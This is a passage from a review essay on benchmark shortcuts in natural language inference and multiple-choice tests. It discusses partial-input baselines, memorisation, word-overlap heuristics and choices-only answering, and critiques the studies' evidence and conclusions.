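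On RTE, an older and smaller NLI dataset, attentiveness was between 97% and 100%. The best hypothesis-only model there beat the majority baseline by 10.5 points, compared with 26 on MultiNLI. So a low partial-input score went with high attentiveness, but a high score did not reliably mean that attentiveness was low. On question pairs from the website Quora, models that saw one question of each pair beat the baseline by up to 15.6 points, yet full-input models were 97% to 100% attentive. Elazar and colleagues make the same point with reading comprehension, where a model given only the question scored as high as 98.5. That evidence is weaker because they inserted the answer into an unrelated passage, where it may have stood out, and the same model scored only 89.6 on the real task.

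They conclude that reliance on the hypothesis depends on the dataset and the model, and contrast this with the "no reliance" they attribute to Srikanth and Rudinger. The two sets of results are more alike than these conclusions suggest. RoBERTa-base changed its answer 73.4% of the time on MultiNLI and gave the right new answer 73% of the time on the edited SNLI examples. The tests differ, so the similar percentages are a coincidence, but both tests found that the model usually responds to a changed premise, though quite often it doesn't.

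The problem was also easy to reduce. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences labelled "neutral" to the training data, T5-large went from 71.5% to 99.7% attentive. Its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3%, so that measure showed no difference between the two models. However, the added pairs were of the same kind as those used to test attentiveness, so the model may have learned little more than to recognise unrelated sentences.

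Elazar and colleagues prompted GPT-3 instead of training it, and it became less attentive as they put more worked examples in the prompt. Its attentiveness on MultiNLI fell from 92.9 with no examples to 62.0 with nine, while its accuracy rose from 53.7 to 77.4. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen the benchmark in training and memorised labels, but that alone doesn't explain the high attentiveness without examples. Perhaps GPT-3 leaned towards "neutral" at first, an answer this test counts as attentive. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) addresses the contamination problem more directly by using newly written items that none of its models can have seen.

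### Hypotheses the model has met before

Large language models may also disregard the premise because the hypothesis was in their training data. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this with pairs of short statements about the same two names. For instance, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas." They replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, giving "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail the hypothesis.

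Separately, they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, as a rough sign of whether its training text had contained the claim. When a model had called the hypothesis true, it was about twice as likely to say, wrongly, that the random premise entailed it. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. (By their own check, 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by accident, so a few of these errors aren't errors.)

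McKenna and colleagues scored models on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. With the original names, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where relying on memory would give the correct label and 10.8 on pairs where it would give the wrong one. Replacing the names with placeholders such as "location X" narrowed the gap from 74 points to 48, which suggests that the names help the model retrieve what it has read. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered changed little.

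Here the conclusion that Srikanth and Rudinger reject is partly true, but for a different reason. The clue depends on what the model has read, not on an annotation artifact, so better-written hypotheses wouldn't remove it. The same difficulty arises with "Paris is the capital of France", which readers already believe. The size of the effect varies. On RTE-1, an early NLI test, PaLM lost only 3.7 points where relying on memory would give the wrong answer, while GPT-3.5 lost 37. All three models are also several generations old.

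### Shortcuts that use the premise

A model can also use the premise without reasoning. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models rely on the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words, or on two narrower versions, one for hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise and one for those that are a complete grammatical unit within it. These rules often work, but "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't entail "The actor danced."

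"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested whether four models trained on MultiNLI rely on shortcut rules, such as assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. Its test set, HANS, was built from templates so that the rules give the right answer on half of the examples and the wrong answer on the other half. The models were nearly perfect where the rules work. Where the rules fail, most accuracies were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Training on MultiNLI does little to correct the word-overlap rule, since 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it.

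A model that follows this rule is sensitive to the premise. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could score almost perfectly on their test, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. It might also get some of Srikanth and Rudinger's edited examples right, if the editors made a hypothesis true by copying its words into the premise. They didn't do this in the ox example, where "desert" became "Sahara". FastText's low scores don't rule this out, because fastText has no direct way to check whether a word occurs in both sentences.

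Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found a subtler pattern of the same kind. In entailed pairs, the hypothesis tends to have a more common verb than the premise. This is partly legitimate, because general words are usually more common than specific ones, and "X whispers to Y" does entail "X talks to Y". But the models also leaned on frequency where it misleads. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned several models on a collection of entailments and compared pairs that fit the pattern with pairs that go against it:

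| Model | Fits pattern, before | Fits pattern, after | Against pattern, before | Against pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

The scores are areas under a curve, where higher is better. For the three smaller models, nearly all of the improvement was on pairs that fit the pattern. The 70B model hardly improved.

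A hypothesis-only model cannot detect a shortcut that depends on both sentences. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with a dataset that copies each SNLI hypothesis three times, once per label, and replaces the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance because identical hypotheses have different labels, while a full-input model can score 100% by reading the label from the premise.

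They then looked for a milder case in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.10%, and adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The 4.5-point gain amounts to 15% of the "hard" examples, those the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one such example, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". Children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras, so the model correctly answered "contradiction".

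Feng and colleagues treat the noun as useless to a human reader, which is debatable. Someone told only that a photo of a boy involves a camera might reasonably guess that he isn't crying. In another of their examples, the noun "train" supports the hypothesis that a boy is playing with toys, since the train could be a toy. Some of the 4.5 points may therefore come from weak but legitimate evidence, though their logical point doesn't depend on the number.

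Some dataset builders still take a low hypothesis-only score as proof that a model needs the premise. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21 to 29, below the 33.3 expected from guessing, and concludes that its examples require reasoning over both sentences. But the scores come from general-purpose chat models, which could not have learned the dataset's artifacts unless they were first trained on its hypotheses. A model would also get a low F1 if it answered "neutral" whenever the premise was missing, which is a sensible answer. If F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, giving the same answer every time scores 16.7.

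A more demanding test checks whether a model's answer is consistent with its other answers. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, had a language model split the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI test examples into single facts. "Two men cut grass by hand", for example, includes the facts that there are two people, that they are men and that the cutting is by hand. If a model labels the whole hypothesis as entailed by the premise, it should label every part as entailed. If it labels the hypothesis as a contradiction, it should label at least one part as a contradiction. If the model took its label from the overall style of the hypothesis, there would be no particular reason for its answers to meet these conditions.

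Six language models, the newest from 2024, scored between 82.1% and 89.8% on the full examples. Their labels for the full examples were consistent with their labels for the parts 74.4% to 87.9% of the time. Some inconsistencies probably come from oddly worded parts, such as "The thing people are trying to get is a Frisbee". But even when a model labelled the full example correctly, its labels for the parts conflicted with that label in 10% to 20% of cases.

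## Multiple-choice benchmarks answered without the question

Developers of large language models rarely report NLI scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3's was the only major model release up to then that had included them. The task was still difficult for models. None of the six they tested exceeded 70% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool models.

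Multiple-choice questions have largely replaced NLI because they are easy to grade and resemble the exams people take. Rudinger and Nishant Balepur, also at the University of Maryland, applied the partial-input test to them. Their choices-only prompt deletes the question and leaves the options. One school-science item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle.

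### Three explanations for good guesses

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave choices-only prompts to four openly available models (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2). They tested the models on ARC, which covers school science; MMLU, which covers 57 mostly academic subjects; and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than the majority baseline. LLaMA-2 had the largest gain, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. The hypothesis-only models of 2018 were trained on thousands of examples, whereas these prompts contained between 5 and 25.

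People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style could be enough to tell them apart. That doesn't explain the results on ARC and MMLU, and Balepur and colleagues therefore tested three more general explanations.

The first explanation they tested was memorization. They showed the models each question with four copies of the right answer, four blanks, or no options at all, so a model could beat the baseline only by remembering the correct letter. Just one result beat it, and barely. But a model might remember the text of a right answer without its letter and recognize it among the options. These prompts would not detect that, because they never show the right answer beside the wrong ones.

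Next they asked whether models judge each option separately or compare them, for example by picking the only even number in a list. They had the models label each option true or false on its own, and converted the labels into a score comparable with ordinary accuracy. If a model calls *k* options true and the right one is among them, it gets 1/*k*. It gets 0 if it calls only wrong options true, and 1/4 if it calls every option false.

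On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they were given all four options together, which suggests that they compare options. On HellaSwag, however, Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher with one option at a time. The conversion also loses some information. A model that rates two options as plausible, but one more than the other, gets 1/2 here, though it might pick the right one if given both together. So part of the gap could arise even if models evaluated every option separately.

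The third explanation was that models work out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this method was about as accurate as the choices-only prompt. Replacing the model's question with a random one from the test lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions contained useful information.

They then checked 50 of LLaMA-2's right answers on ARC by hand, along with 50 wrong ones. For 43 of the right answers, LLaMA-2 had invented a question that one of the options answered, and about 18 of those questions (42%) meant the same as the original. None of the questions behind the wrong answers did. Recovering the question that often is impressive, but it leaves most of the 50 right answers unexplained. They recommend reporting partial-input scores alongside the majority baseline, as the 2018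 paper on NLI did.

### Two questions with the same options

A model that can answer correctly without the question may still use it when it is given, as with premises in natural language inference. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* with a contrast set of paired items that have the same options but different correct answers.

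In their illustration, two questions have the same two options, "the sun" and "the rain". The answer to one question is "the sun" and the answer to the other is "the rain". Suppose a model ignores the question and picks "the sun" with probability *p*. It is right with probability *p* on the first question and 1 − *p* on the second, so its expected accuracy is

(*p* + (1 − *p*)) / 2 = 50%

however good it is at spotting likely answers. The bird-and-pie sentences in DPR work in the same way.

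Good wrong options are hard to write, so Balepur and Rudinger took theirs from existing tests. They searched 7,611 commonsense questions for pairs in which the right answer to each question closely resembled a wrong option for the other. The two right answers could then serve as the options for both questions. They used each question at most once and obtained 820 questions.

They ran 12 models on the original questions and on the contrast set, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of models that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Barring ties, this means only four of the 66 pairs swapped with five examples and three with ten.

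Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the 12 models owes its rank mainly to shortcuts. That conclusion is reasonable, but a model's rank is little guide to how much shortcuts raised its score. If every model gained 20 points from shortcuts, removing those points would leave the order unchanged and tau at 1. Better models also tended to have higher choices-only accuracy, so shortcuts could have widened the gaps between models without changing their order. The evidence is also limited to commonsense questions with two options each.

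### Reasoning without a question

The models in both 2024 studies answered without writing out any reasoning. Newer models can reason in writing first, which might help them exploit the options and also gives researchers text to examine. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. Reasoning improved accuracy in 25 of 36 model-benchmark combinations when models saw the whole item, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Still, GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC without the questions. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's choices-only accuracy only slightly.

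The researchers then sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models on ARC by strategy. Some strategies were shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled relevant facts, rejected options that were false in themselves (rabbits don't eat mice), noticed what the options had in common, or tried to guess the question. Their guesses matched the original question in 83% of the cases where they answered correctly and 9% of those where they didn't. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

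Balepur and colleagues take this as evidence that choices-only success can come from skills the test is meant to measure, or from more impressive ones. But a gap like this would appear even if guessing the question had not helped, because a model that has already chosen an option can make up a question to fit it. That question will often resemble the original if the option is right, but seldom if it is wrong. In their regression, trying to guess the question did not predict success on either benchmark.

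The written reasoning also may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues tested this in three ways. Models mostly kept the same answer when asked to reason, and GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted oddities in 42 items, such as a duplicated option or the word "banana", the models always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer. These checks would catch reasoning that contradicts the answer or leaves out an obvious clue, but not a model that picks an option for its style and then gives a plausible reason for it. The researchers call the reasoning "soft evidence".

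In one case, the model's reasoning revealed a flaw in the item that the researchers could confirm. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved the exothermic reaction item without the question by choosing the car engine, the only option not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

### When a guessable item is flawed

Other researchers see choices-only success as a reason to distrust the benchmarks. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They describe its accuracy as a lower bound on the share of items that can be solved without the question, but some of its answers must be lucky guesses. If a model solves a share *s* of the items and guesses the rest with chance *c*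 of being right, its accuracy is *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, so

*s* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Share solved, allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

These are still large shares, especially since two of the benchmarks are attempts to fix earlier ones. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, and TruthfulQA v2 was cut to two options per item after others showed that models could find the odd one out. However, the scores come from training on each benchmark's own options. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro with that training and 23% without it. Chandak and colleagues accept that a model does not necessarily use these shortcuts when it can see the question.

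They also object more broadly that multiple choice tests whether a model can recognize a right answer, while users need it to produce one. They had models answer without options and used another model to compare each answer with the correct one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and several models changed rank. This objection doesn't depend on models succeeding with the choices alone, so showing that they can infer the question doesn't rebut it.

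Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, treat choices-only success as a sign that models saw the test in training. They remove an item if seven leading open models all answer it correctly, with high confidence, from the options alone. Such agreement could equally mean that the item is easy to guess. This rule removed 4.37% of MMLU, 3.45% of ARC and none of CommonsenseQA. Accuracy fell after filtering, but the filtering also removed far more items for being easy, including 64% of ARC. The ranking of 29 models hardly changed, with Kendall's tau between 0.95 and 0.98.

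Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, including Rudinger, reply in *BenchMarker* (2026) that both groups ignore how a model succeeds. For example, if an item's options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker*, a tool for auditing benchmarks, counts only the first as a shortcut. It has three models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It flags the item if they answer correctly but guess a question with a different meaning from the original.

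On TruthfulQA, the models solved 83% of items without the question, but *BenchMarker* flagged only 6%, even though its rule is stricter than the 2025 paper's view of what is harmless. Under this rule, a model counts as using a shortcut if it recalls a fact or rejects a false option without recovering the question.

The 6% may be too low. GPT-5 judges whether the two questions match, and its agreement with human labels was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.61). The reported accuracy and F1 score imply that it missed roughly a quarter of the items that people labelled as shortcuts. The models also guess the question after they answer. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink, then guess a question about recycling, and the item would not be counted as a shortcut.

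Even if a model actually infers the question from the answer choices, those choices give away enough that it doesn't need to read the question. Like the hypothesis "Experts were sentient", such an item may still test knowledge, but a right answer can't show that the model understood the question.

*BenchMarker* also tests whether flawed items affect model rankings. Removing items with shortcuts left the order of ten models unchanged. This is weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless, because removing the same number of random items didn't change the order either, and no model's accuracy moved by more than half a point. Removing items with two or more writing errors, such as unclear wording or implausible wrong options, moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth, a larger shift than random removal produced. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judged items on 7 of the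 19 writing rules, so it may have removed items that it found confusing itself.

### Stronger models and harder options

All the models in these four studies are older than the best ones available in late 2026. A later experiment suggests that better models are better at guessing from the options alone. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 four-option exam questions for Ukrainian judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders per item, and removed any item the model answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same items without the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%.

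A model can beat chance by favouring one position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% because it answered A 92% of the time and A was the most common right answer. To rule this out, Ovcharov took 400 of the remaining items and put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the right answer in a given position equals how often it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to 1. For GPT-5.6 they added up to 2.009, an average accuracy of about 50%.

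Ovcharov found no sign that memorization explains the result, though it is possible because the exam and its answers had been public since July 2024. He hid one wrong option from each item and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at answering those items without the question than the others.

One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". Anyone who knows the civil code can see which phrase comes from it. In a sense this supports Balepur and colleagues, because the guess requires legal knowledge. But a judge also has to know which rule applies to a case, and an item like this can't test that if the other options don't sound like law. Most of the 18 models Ovcharov tested gained almost nothing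 from the options and only four had a sizeable advantage, so the options mainly raise the scores of the strongest models.

When models can see the question, the multiple-choice format may instead favour the weaker ones. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, extended the idea behind the sun and rain pair by combining the options of several questions. With five questions about one passage, a model has to match each question to one of 20 options, many of which are plausible answers to another question. This should greatly lower the score of a model that relies on eliminating bad options, but not the score of one that recognizes the right answer.

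On QuALITY, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 24. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 25 points to 46, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Ordinary multiple choice had put the models in nearly the right order but greatly understated the differences between them. A comparison of rankings, like the one in 2024, can't detect that understatement.

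*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, found the same tendency when it removed the options. Accuracy fell by 31.3 points, and the average lead of each company's larger model over its smaller one grew from 10.1 points to 13.4. Part of the overall fall may simply be because many multiple-choice questions are too vague to answer without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions for similar reasons.
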